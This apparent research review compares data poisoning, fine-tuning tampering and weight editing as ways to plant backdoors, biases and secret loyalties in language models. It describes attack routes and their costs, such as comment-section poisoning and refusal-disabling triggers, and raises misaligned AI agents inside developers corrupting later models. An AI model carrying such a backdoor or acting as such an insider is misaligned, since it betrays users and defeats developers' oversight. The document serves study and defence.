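# Data poisoning, fine-tuning tampering and direct weight editing compared as threats to AI models

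## How a model is built and where it can be corrupted

A data poisoner plants harmful examples in data that somebody else will use to train a model. Someone who tampers with fine-tuning controls a further round of training. A weight editor changes the finished model's stored numbers without an ordinary training run. All three attacks can produce a model that passes its usual tests and misbehaves later, but they require very different kinds of access and leave different traces.

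### From web text to a working model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, which together determine what the model does with any input. Engineers don't write these weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a training algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. This creates a security problem. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that a security tool can flag an altered line in ordinary software, where people write explicit instructions, but a trained model has no such lines to check.

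The adjustment itself is simple arithmetic on an enormous scale. Suppose the model has read the start of a sentence and gives the true next word a probability of 0.1. The training algorithm turns this into a loss, a number for how wrong the guess was, by taking the negative logarithm: about 2.3. Had the probability been 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.1. For every weight the algorithm then works out the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

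new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. In practice, the algorithm averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step. A planted example goes through the same arithmetic as a legitimate one. It shifts the weights toward producing the text it contains, and the finished weights don't record which examples changed them.

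Developers build a model in several stages. They first collect text, much of it from the public web, then remove duplicates and filter out material they don't want. Pretraining comes next and is the longest and most expensive stage. It takes weeks or months of gradient updates on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not yet work well as an assistant.

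Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model toward the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, often on mathematics or coding problems where a program can check the result. Post-training datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and most come from private sources.

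Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. If a run crashes, the developer can resume it from a checkpoint. An investigator can also compare later weights against a checkpoint, and Banerjee and Aarne note that developers routinely record the model's loss on held-out data alongside each one. The final checkpoint is the product, a set of files that the developer copies to the servers that answer users. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, these files take up about two terabytes.

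The developer adds filters, tools, and a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) around the weights. Some developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model through an interface, sometimes with an option to fine-tune it on their own data. Training often continues after release, partly on feedback from users. Developers also train new models on the output of existing ones, so a corrupted model can become a source of corrupted data.

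### Three routes, by what the attacker controls

Of the three kinds of attacker, the data poisoner has the least control over the model. In the threat model of *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a paper on one such attack, the attacker can't alter the weights after training or influence deployment, the optimisation procedure or its settings. The attacker can only supply examples, which must get into somebody else's dataset and survive that person's filters. However, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test attacks against it. A stranger planting examples on the web usually lacks that knowledge and can't run such tests.

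Someone who tampers with fine-tuning controls the fine-tuning run. Depending on the setting, they may choose all the data, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and even the loss function, so that training rewards the hidden behaviour directly. They can also test the result and try again.

An attacker who edits weights directly needs to read and write the weight file, and can then calculate a change to particular weights and apply it. A model swap is also an attack on the file. The attacker trains a corrupted model elsewhere and puts its file in place of the real one. Training produced the substitute, but the attack on the victim consists of replacing a file, so Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) treats a swap as involving no data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct weight changes below data poisoning as a threat,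 but make an exception for swaps.

Several cases sit near the borders:

- An employee who slips examples into a post-training dataset is poisoning data, because colleagues will run the training with their own settings. If the same employee alters the loss function or the training code, that is fine-tuning tampering.
- A customer who runs a fine-tuning job through a developer's interface controls the run, even if the developer fixes most of the settings. The customer chooses every example and gets to use the result. But an honest customer who uploads a dataset that someone else has corrupted is a victim of data poisoning.
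- A user who coaxes bad answers out of a chatbot and rates them highly, hoping the developer will train on the ratings, is poisoning data.
- A publisher of open models may have fine-tuned the weights or edited them. The person who downloads the file sees the same thing either way.

Some attacks fall outside all three routes. Swapping the system prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. An architecture backdoor alters the code that defines how the network computes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which closes a multi-year US intelligence research programme on hidden model manipulation, treats architecture backdoors as a separate category from data poisoning and weight poisoning.

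Other sources define these categories differently, which matters when comparing their results. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "model poisoning" for any attack in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Fendley and colleagues use the same term for altering the training procedure, and they exclude attacks on models that have already finished training. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, groups changes made during and after training as "weight poisoning". Its "data poisoning" category assumes an adversary with full control over training, far more than a web publisher has. A high success rate published under the label "data poisoning" may therefore come from an experiment in which the attacker controlled all of training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, classify attacks by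 whether they occur before, during or after fine-tuning.

### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

An attacker's goal is separate from how they gain access. The crudest goal is sabotage, which means making the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Ordinary performance tests should catch much of this. Li and colleagues describe a related problem, safety alignment drift, in which further training shifts the model's general willingness to refuse requests. This drift doesn't depend on a secret signal and sometimes happens without an attacker.

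A biased model slants its answers on some subject, for instance in favour of a government, whoever is asking. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying way to turn a model to an attacker's ends, since an evaluator can find the slant by putting many questions on the subject. (Removing it, or agreeing on what neutral would look like, is harder.)

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is in the input. The trigger can be an odd string of characters, a writing style, a topic or, in *MetaBackdoor*, the length of the input. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code for everyone except one organisation. An evaluator who never supplies the trigger sees only normal behaviour.

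A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of one person or organisation, the "principal". *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes such loyalties by how broad the conditions are that activate them and how broad the range of actions is that the model then takes. When both are narrow, a secret loyalty is a backdoor that benefits somebody, such as a password that makes the model insert one fixed flaw. When both are broad, the model looks for a chance to help its principal in every interaction and chooses the means itself. Banerjee and Aarne use the term only for this broader kind, which needs no trigger. They judged that current models lacked the situational awareness and agency for it but might gain them in the near future.

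A secret loyalty is, by definition, intentional. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, but from outside it looked much like a mild secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that a deliberate loyalty at least gives defenders a starting point that accidental misalignment does not, because it favours a specific principal. An auditor can list likely principals and test for each.

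### Measuring an attack

Suppose a company trains a model to sort customer emails into "urgent" and "routine". An attacker has planted 50 of the 10,000 training emails. Each planted email is an urgent message that contains the trigger and is labeled "routine". The poison count is 50 and the poison rate is 0.5%.

The company tests the result on 1,000 ordinary emails. The model sorts 937 correctly, a clean accuracy of 93.7%, where a model trained on clean data would have sorted 940, or 94.0%. The gap is too small to notice. The attacker then adds the trigger to 200 urgent emails. The model files 180 of them as routine, an attack success rate of 90%. Without the trigger, it misfiles only 11 of the same 200, so the trigger causes most of the errors. Later the company trains the model further on fresh, untampered emails, and the success rate falls to 30%. This 30% is the attack's persistence,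 which Fendley and colleagues define as the attack success rate measured again after some change to the model.

Scoring is harder for a model that writes text because there is often no single right label. Researchers need a rule or a second model to judge whether an answer counts as a success, and they replace clean accuracy with broader measures of performance on untriggered inputs. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Pass@32 counts a test as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently works 5% of the time, pass@32 is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the attacker gets one try or many.

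### Who might attack, and what to ask of each route

| Attacker | What they can reach | Routes open to them |
|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Pages and code that developers collect | Data poisoning, mainly in pretraining |
| Data contractor | Examples and ratings for post-training | Data poisoning |
| Fine-tuning customer | A training run on the developer's model | Fine-tuning tampering |
| Publisher of open models | A complete weight file and every setting | Fine-tuning tampering, weight editing |
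| Employee | Depends on the job | Potentially all three |
| State intruder | Whatever stolen credentials open | Potentially all three |
| AI agent inside a developer | The data, code and rewards it works on | Potentially all three |

These people overlap, since a state can recruit an employee or place someone with a contractor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) mentions infiltrated contractors as a way to gain access to fine-tuning data. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers. They leave ordinary criminals off their list of main suspects because, they argue, ransomware or theft pays better for less effort. Among employees, they worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls. Junior staff can do damage too. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of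 TikTok, sabotaged model training by tampering with code.

AI agents are the newest insiders in the security sense, because developers now give them the sort of access an employee has. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Across the leading companies, agents also generate and filter pretraining data and supply the reward signal in post-training. A misaligned agent doing this work could corrupt later models. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models were probably not capable enough to try this, but Pistillo and colleagues, writing in November, say the risks could already begin to materialise.

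It is hard to establish how often anyone has corrupted a model in these ways. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, and that their programme's detectors had found no coordinated attack among public models. But they also call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, so the lack of detections is weak evidence that no attacks occurred. Banerjee and Aarne count one real case from 2025, in which a security researcher gave the model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor by planting text in public code repositories.

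With so few incidents to go on, a comparison of the routes has to rest mostly on experiments and on five questions:

1. **Access.** What must the attacker be able to reach: a web page, a dataset, a training run or the weight file?
2. **Cost.** How many examples, how much computing power and skill, and how much risk of prison or retaliation?
3. **Persistence.** Does the corruption survive the training that comes after it? This weighs most on someone who poisons pretraining data, since all of post-training still lies ahead.
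4. **Detectability.** What could an investigator find, and would it be in the data, the weights, the logs or the model's behaviour?
5. **Defence.** Which measures stop the attack, and do they still work when the attacker is an insider?

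## Poisoned documents in the pretraining data

Anyone who can put text on the public web can try to poison a pretraining corpus, the body of text from which a base model learns. The attacker needs no password or contact with the developer, but never sees the training run and may wait months for a model trained on the text to appear. The attack succeeds only if the planted text ends up in the data the model trains on, and in a large enough amount to change the model's behavior.

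### From web page to training corpus

Most large text corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, adds a new snapshot roughly every month. Developers extract the readable text from each page's code, discard menus and other clutter, and then filter the pages and remove duplicates. Commercial developers also run their own crawlers and publish little about what those collect.

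For years, researchers who studied poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could gain that ability. One way is through image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, so anyone who buys an expired domain can change what later users receive from it. For $60 a year in domain fees, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. The researchers bought a few such domains, served nothing harmful, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulated attack on their own machines, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed how a model classified a chosen image 60%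 of the time.

Attackers could also have poisoned training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and although volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, an edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot. Because the timing of snapshots was predictable, an attacker could have made edits just before an article was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, though they made no edits themselves and expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

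These numbers apply to the web of 2022 and 2023. Since then, the maintainers of six image datasets have published cryptographic hashes, which developers can use to check whether an image has changed, and the researchers have warned Wikipedia. The lapsed-domain trick also doesn't carry over directly to text corpora. Developers usually build these from stored copies of pages, so an attacker has to change a page before the crawler visits it.

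Wikipedia is also a small target, supplying only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore studied the comment sections under ordinary web pages. They took pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with planted ones on their own copies, and ran the result through the tools that produced Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real sites. The last column below applies their percentages to a million crawled pages.

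| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters keep the page | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English-language filter keeps the page | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter keeps the page | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13% of pages make it into the corpus, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents there would have to poison about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

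That estimate assumes the attacker picks pages blindly, so most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. A sensible attacker would skip those pages. About 4% of pages with comment sections get through, so 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 successful comments. But only about 23% of the pages with comments in the researchers' survey of platforms accepted posts without an account, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show what spam protection the live site runs. The real number of attempts could be well below or well above 190,000.

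Online advertising, the other channel they examined, failed. They found no text advertisements in the crawl's more than one million advertising slots, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts.

### How a model learns to react to a trigger

Suppose a planted document starts as ordinary prose, then contains the trigger, then continues with random tokens. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit a language model reads and writes.) At first, the model gives high probability to sensible continuations of the prose. It gives the random token that comes next a tiny probability, say one in a billion, which gives a loss of about 20.7.

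Training can't teach the model to predict fresh random tokens, but it can still lower the loss on them by making the model spread probability evenly across its vocabulary instead of favoring sensible prose. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token then has a probability of 1 in 200,000, and the loss drops to about 12.2. The gradient from this document therefore pushes the model toward producing gibberish.

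If the model did this everywhere, it would predict ordinary text much worse, and the gradients from ordinary documents push the weights strongly away from that. Doing it only when the trigger has just appeared, and writing normally otherwise, lowers the loss on both kinds of document. A single step moves the weights only slightly toward this conditional behavior, but every further planted document moves them the same way, and after enough of them the behavior shows up in what the model writes.

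### How many documents it takes

The largest pretraining experiment on how many poisoned documents an attack needs is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Alexandra Souly of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues there, at Anthropic and at the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, which meant 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to see how more clean data affected models of the same size.

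They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus, and ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and poison count three times. The backdoor was the gibberish response described above. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it directly on a base model, whereas a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests makes sense only after post-training has taught the model to refuse them.

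To test a model, the team had it continue each of 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so gibberish scores higher than fluent text. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it worked at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200 points. The curves in Anthropic's account of the study show an increase of about 240 points for the smallest model and more than 400 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 500 documents, the increase was roughly 355 to 460 points across all four sizes. In the two largest sizes, the attack had almost no effect until the model had read 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then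 the effect rose steeply.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The poison rate was about 22 times lower for the largest model, but the attack worked at least as well.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the timing and density of poisoned documents during training matter. For these experiments, they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints, and a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

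For the timing, they took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the very end, and fed each one batches made up entirely of poison. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches. The model that had already read nearly its whole corpus was no more resistant than the one that had read a quarter of it. (The researchers held the learning rate constant for this comparison. With Pythia's original settings, results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier.)

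Souly and colleagues varied how often a batch contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). Once the model had seen a given number of poisoned examples, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference. But when those batches contained a higher proportion of poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the same behaviour. The researchers hypothesise that the effect depends on the number of successive gradient steps that include poison. Fifty poisoned examples in one batch contribute to only one averaged step, while the same fifty spread over fifty batches contribute to fifty steps, each building on the last. If they are right, someone who poisons web pages benefits without any extra effort, because developers shuffle their data and a few hundred documents in a huge corpus will rarely share a batch.

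### Why the count matters more than the rate

Before this study, researchers usually described an attack by its poison rate, typically assumed to be 0.1%, on the intuition that clean data dilutes the poison. But clean documents don't contain the trigger, so the gradient steps from another billion of them would barely change how the model responds to it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset whatever dilution there is. Model size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the number of poisoned documents also determined the outcome when Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the amount of clean text.

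The count of planted tokens also predicted the effect better than the rate did in experiments by Graf and colleagues, who used poison without a trigger. Ordinary text on the subject can contradict this kind of poison. They planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how far each model's preference shifted. They set the poison by rate, but the count follows from the size of each corpus. At a rate of 0.01%, their 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. At 0.001%, their 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The smaller model was trained on only 26,000 planted tokens at that lower rate, and its preference shifted by 3 points. However, these are small models trained on many repeats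 of a few dozen texts, and the researchers didn't design the experiment to compare count with rate.

Any estimate for the largest models is an extrapolation. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of a hypothetical 15-trillion-token corpus, they would need 15 billion poisoned tokens, or about 9 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If 250 documents were still enough, the poisoned share would be only 0.0000028% of the corpus. But 15 trillion tokens is nearly 60 times the largest corpus in the study, and a model trained on that much text could have far more than 13 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison such a model. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for more harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training, which earlier researchers found harder to instil than gibberish.

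Anthropic also plays down how much the finding helps an attacker. It argues that the main obstacle was always getting data into the corpus, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer. That is fair for an attacker with such a guarantee, but a stranger leaving comments has only a small chance with each page, so feasibility depends on how many documents the attack needs. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, the stranger would have to try 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and nearly 7 billion to place nine million.

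### Teaching a secret that the corpus never contains

Even a developer who knew the trigger could not catch every backdoor by searching the corpus for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data.

The method works because text affects the weights only through its gradient. If a text's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the secret's, training on that text changes the weights in much the same way as training on the secret itself. The researchers measured the match by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. They used their own model to search for texts with a high cosine, scattered those texts through a corpus, and trained fresh models on it.

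The method worked in models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned. The secret responses were random tokens, so a clean model would rank a given token among its 20 most likely guesses only about once in 2,500 tries. The best result, in the largest model, had a less than 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of arising randomly. Performance on standard benchmarks didn't suffer. The method was meant to protect dataset owners, who could use such a secret to prove that somebody had trained on their data without permission.

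This attack demands much more than writing comments, because the attacker has to train a model similar to the victim's and then pay for the search. The stand-in texts are also incoherent, and in a 2025 preprint of *Winter Soldier*, an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every one as low quality. The researchers planted meaningless secrets rather than useful behaviours, and did not test whether the secrets survive post-training. Indirect poisoning is therefore a proof of principle in small models, but it establishes that searching the training data for a suspected trigger and finding nothing cannot rule out a backdoor.

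### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used the lapsed-domain trick on two image datasets. They found one domain that fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. Since then, people have openly tried to poison training data. For each attempt, it helps to ask separately whether the text got into a corpus, whether a developer trained on it, and whether it changed the model.

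The strongest claim concerns DeepSeek R1, the only real case that Banerjee and Aarne count. If text planted in code repositories gave the model its backdoor, the answer to all three questions is yes. This is hard to confirm because the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't search the data for the planted text. They also have no otherwise identical model, trained without that text, to compare with R1.

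Because the weights are open, someone can test the claim by running the model offline, supplying the trigger, and seeing whether it produces a planted response too odd to be a lucky guess. The model has to be offline because many chatbots search the web while answering, and a chatbot that finds the planted page can repeat it without having trained on it. Without a documented test of this kind, the attack's success has been reported but not demonstrated.

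In 2026, activists began organised attempts to spoil training data in bulk, which the press called the "poison AI" movement (TechRadar, *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*). Their best-known project is Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners who join configure their servers to send AI crawlers this material instead of their real pages. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), published at the launch, quoted the organisers as writing that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members worked for major US AI companies.

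Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced what happened to the material, starting with 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. In communities devoted to the fight over AI, only 4.6% of the actions that people discussed or took against AI involved data poisoning. Far more involved tools that artists use to protect images. Poison Fountain depends heavily on its developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its forum. The researchers also examined a sample of 322 documents and found faulty logic, invented facts or misused programming tools in 68% of them.

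The researchers then searched Common Crawl's six snapshots from January to June 2026 for pages from eight sites that activists had publicly named as running such tools. They found 564 different documents, but only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The rest came from tarpits, which serve crawlers endless generated pages to waste their time. All the captured pages came from sites run by the tools' own developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archive.

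Pages that get into the archive may also not reach a training corpus. Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a large public pretraining dataset, and found a single tarpit page among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's crawls stop in mid-2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so its absence there is not evidence that it stays out of training corpora.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the material, so whether it does any harm is unknown. The 250-document result is less encouraging for activists than it may seem, because every poisoned document in that experiment paired the same trigger with the same kind of response, so all the gradients pushed the same way. Poison Fountain's mistakes are unrelated to each other. For example, one program has two branches of its logic reversed, and one news item names a baseball team that doesn't exist. These push the weights in unrelated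 directions, and correct documents on the same subjects counteract them. A great deal of such material might still make a model somewhat worse, but there is no reason to expect a few hundred documents to do it.

One success that activists claim probably wasn't data poisoning. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on pages that the engine has just found, so the system most likely retrieved the false posts and repeated them, with no change to any model's weights. Deleting the posts would fix that, whereas removing a backdoor would take further training.

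### What the attacker cannot control

Once the text is online, whether it enters the training data depends on choices that the developer makes and the attacker can't see: which crawls to use, which kinds of site to favour and where to set the filters. An attacker can test text against the filters of an open corpus like Dolma 3, whose makers publish their tools, but not against those of a company that keeps its methods private. Testing may not help much, though. Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, and the comments' survival rate didn't improve significantly.

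Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tried this on four kinds of poison. Random characters of the sort that teach a model to produce gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents. In documents meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore destroy most poison of the kind that worked in the 250-document experiment, but a fluent slant would often survive.

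This is also why the two figures, 0.13% of pages and 250 documents, can't be combined to work out what an attack would require. Graf and colleagues followed natural-sounding questions and answers of about 38 words through the filters, while Souly and colleagues planted documents of more than a thousand tokens that were largely gibberish. The lowest rate Graf and colleagues tested for shifting a preference came to about 520,000 planted tokens for their largest model, or roughly 10,000 comments. At their survival rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to plant that many, though a smaller dose might also have had some effect.

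Less text exists in less widely used languages, so an attacker can more easily supply a large share of it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

Later training on clean data can weaken or remove the effects of poisoned documents. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose of poison shifted the preference by 19 percentage points, but ordinary instruction tuning on clean data cut the shift to 2.6 points. Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoors faded under further training on clean data and did not survive post-training. More ambitious backdoors, aimed at models that act as agents, may respond differently to later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built both a pretraining and a post-training pipeline to study them in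 *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

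## Poisoned examples in the post-training data

An attacker who plants examples in the post-training data faces much less uncertainty than one who poisons web pages. The examples don't have to be collected by a crawler and pass a series of filters, and less training on clean data follows them. But the attacker first has to get them into a smaller, mostly private dataset.

Contractors have the most obvious opportunity to poison post-training data, since developers pay them to write model answers and choose between pairs of answers. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, assume the attacker is a contractor, annotator or dataset provider who can add a few examples. Publishers of open datasets can reach many developers at once, because anyone who trains on a dataset also trains on any poisoned examples in it. Researchers routinely reuse Alpaca, for instance, a public set of 52,000 instructions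 and answers. Users have less influence, because the developer decides which conversations and ratings to keep. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Training*, consider employees and misaligned models the most capable attackers, since both can access the datasets and the rewards directly.

Outsiders can sometimes poison training data through a safety system. In *rapid response*, a developer retrains its safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests, on new attacks soon after they appear. An attacker's inputs can therefore end up in the classifier's training data. In the experiments in *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of that data made the classifier miss 87% of harmful queries that carried the trigger.

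A single post-training example shapes behaviour more directly than a single web page does. A web page only teaches the model what kind of text tends to follow other text, whereas a fine-tuning example pairs a request with a reply, which is the situation the assistant will face. Developers usually compute the loss on the reply alone, so the whole gradient serves to change how the assistant answers.

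### Fifty to a hundred examples

After their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their proportion during fine-tuning. They tried to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion weights, a backdoor that switches off its refusals. Each training set combined three kinds of example: ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions that contained the trigger and received a harmful answer. They included one refusal for every poisoned example to teach the model to stay safe when the trigger was absent. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained on each dataset for a single pass.

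This hundredfold increase made little difference. The team summarised the results with a formula:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and n matters less. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. With 40, the rates are 85% and 84%. The formula came from a computer search, and the researchers warn that others might fit about as well, so it is not a reliable guide to much larger datasets.

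One of the models was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it. The model still refused 93% of harmful requests that carried a similar but wrong trigger. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%. The same fine-tuning without any poison lowered the score to 50%, so the drop came from the fine-tuning itself and is not a sign of poisoning.

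Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which here stands in for a developer's own training run. In one version, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. The backdoor that suppressed refusals needed more poisoned examples than it had in Llama. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains models, so the researchers couldn't determine why.

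Training settings, which a contractor can't choose, made a bigger difference than clean data. In the German experiment, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The order of the data mattered too. In Llama, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered through the dataset, as ordinary shuffling would leave them. Poisoned examples at the end of a run had little effect if the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then.

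Tan and colleagues later found a similar threshold with poison that contained no harmful answers. Their planted examples paired questions containing a trigger with a short, innocuous reply. Beyond about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights began to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger, up to about 80% of the time. Dataset size, which ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, again mattered little. GPT-3.5 mostly gave the innocuous reply and stopped there, so a model's earlier safety training can limit what such a backdoor achieves.

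### Does a larger model need less poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful, and each model went through its dataset five times. The researchers tried three kinds of poison:

- helpful answers to harmful requests
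- hostile commentary on Joe Biden, to imitate a news dataset that someone has balanced badly
- computer code that was safe or insecure depending on the year given in the prompt

Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully they showed the unwanted behaviour. Bowen and colleagues then subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards, to measure how much of the behaviour it had learned from the data.

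Larger models generally learned more from the poisoned examples. For harmful requests, the learned score rose by 0.063 for each unit of the logarithm of the number of weights. If that is a natural logarithm, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher. The corresponding gain for political bias was about 0.09. Both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. The code experiment, the only one of the three that involved a backdoor, had a gain of about 0.06 with a p-value of 0.13, so the trend could be due to chance.

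Google's Gemma 2 was the one family that reversed the trend, with larger versions learning less from the poisoned data. Without Gemma 2, the trend is statistically significant for all three datasets after five passes, but dropping the only exception after seeing the results is a poor way to test whether the trend holds. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable, or that distillation (training a model on a larger model's output) may have contributed.

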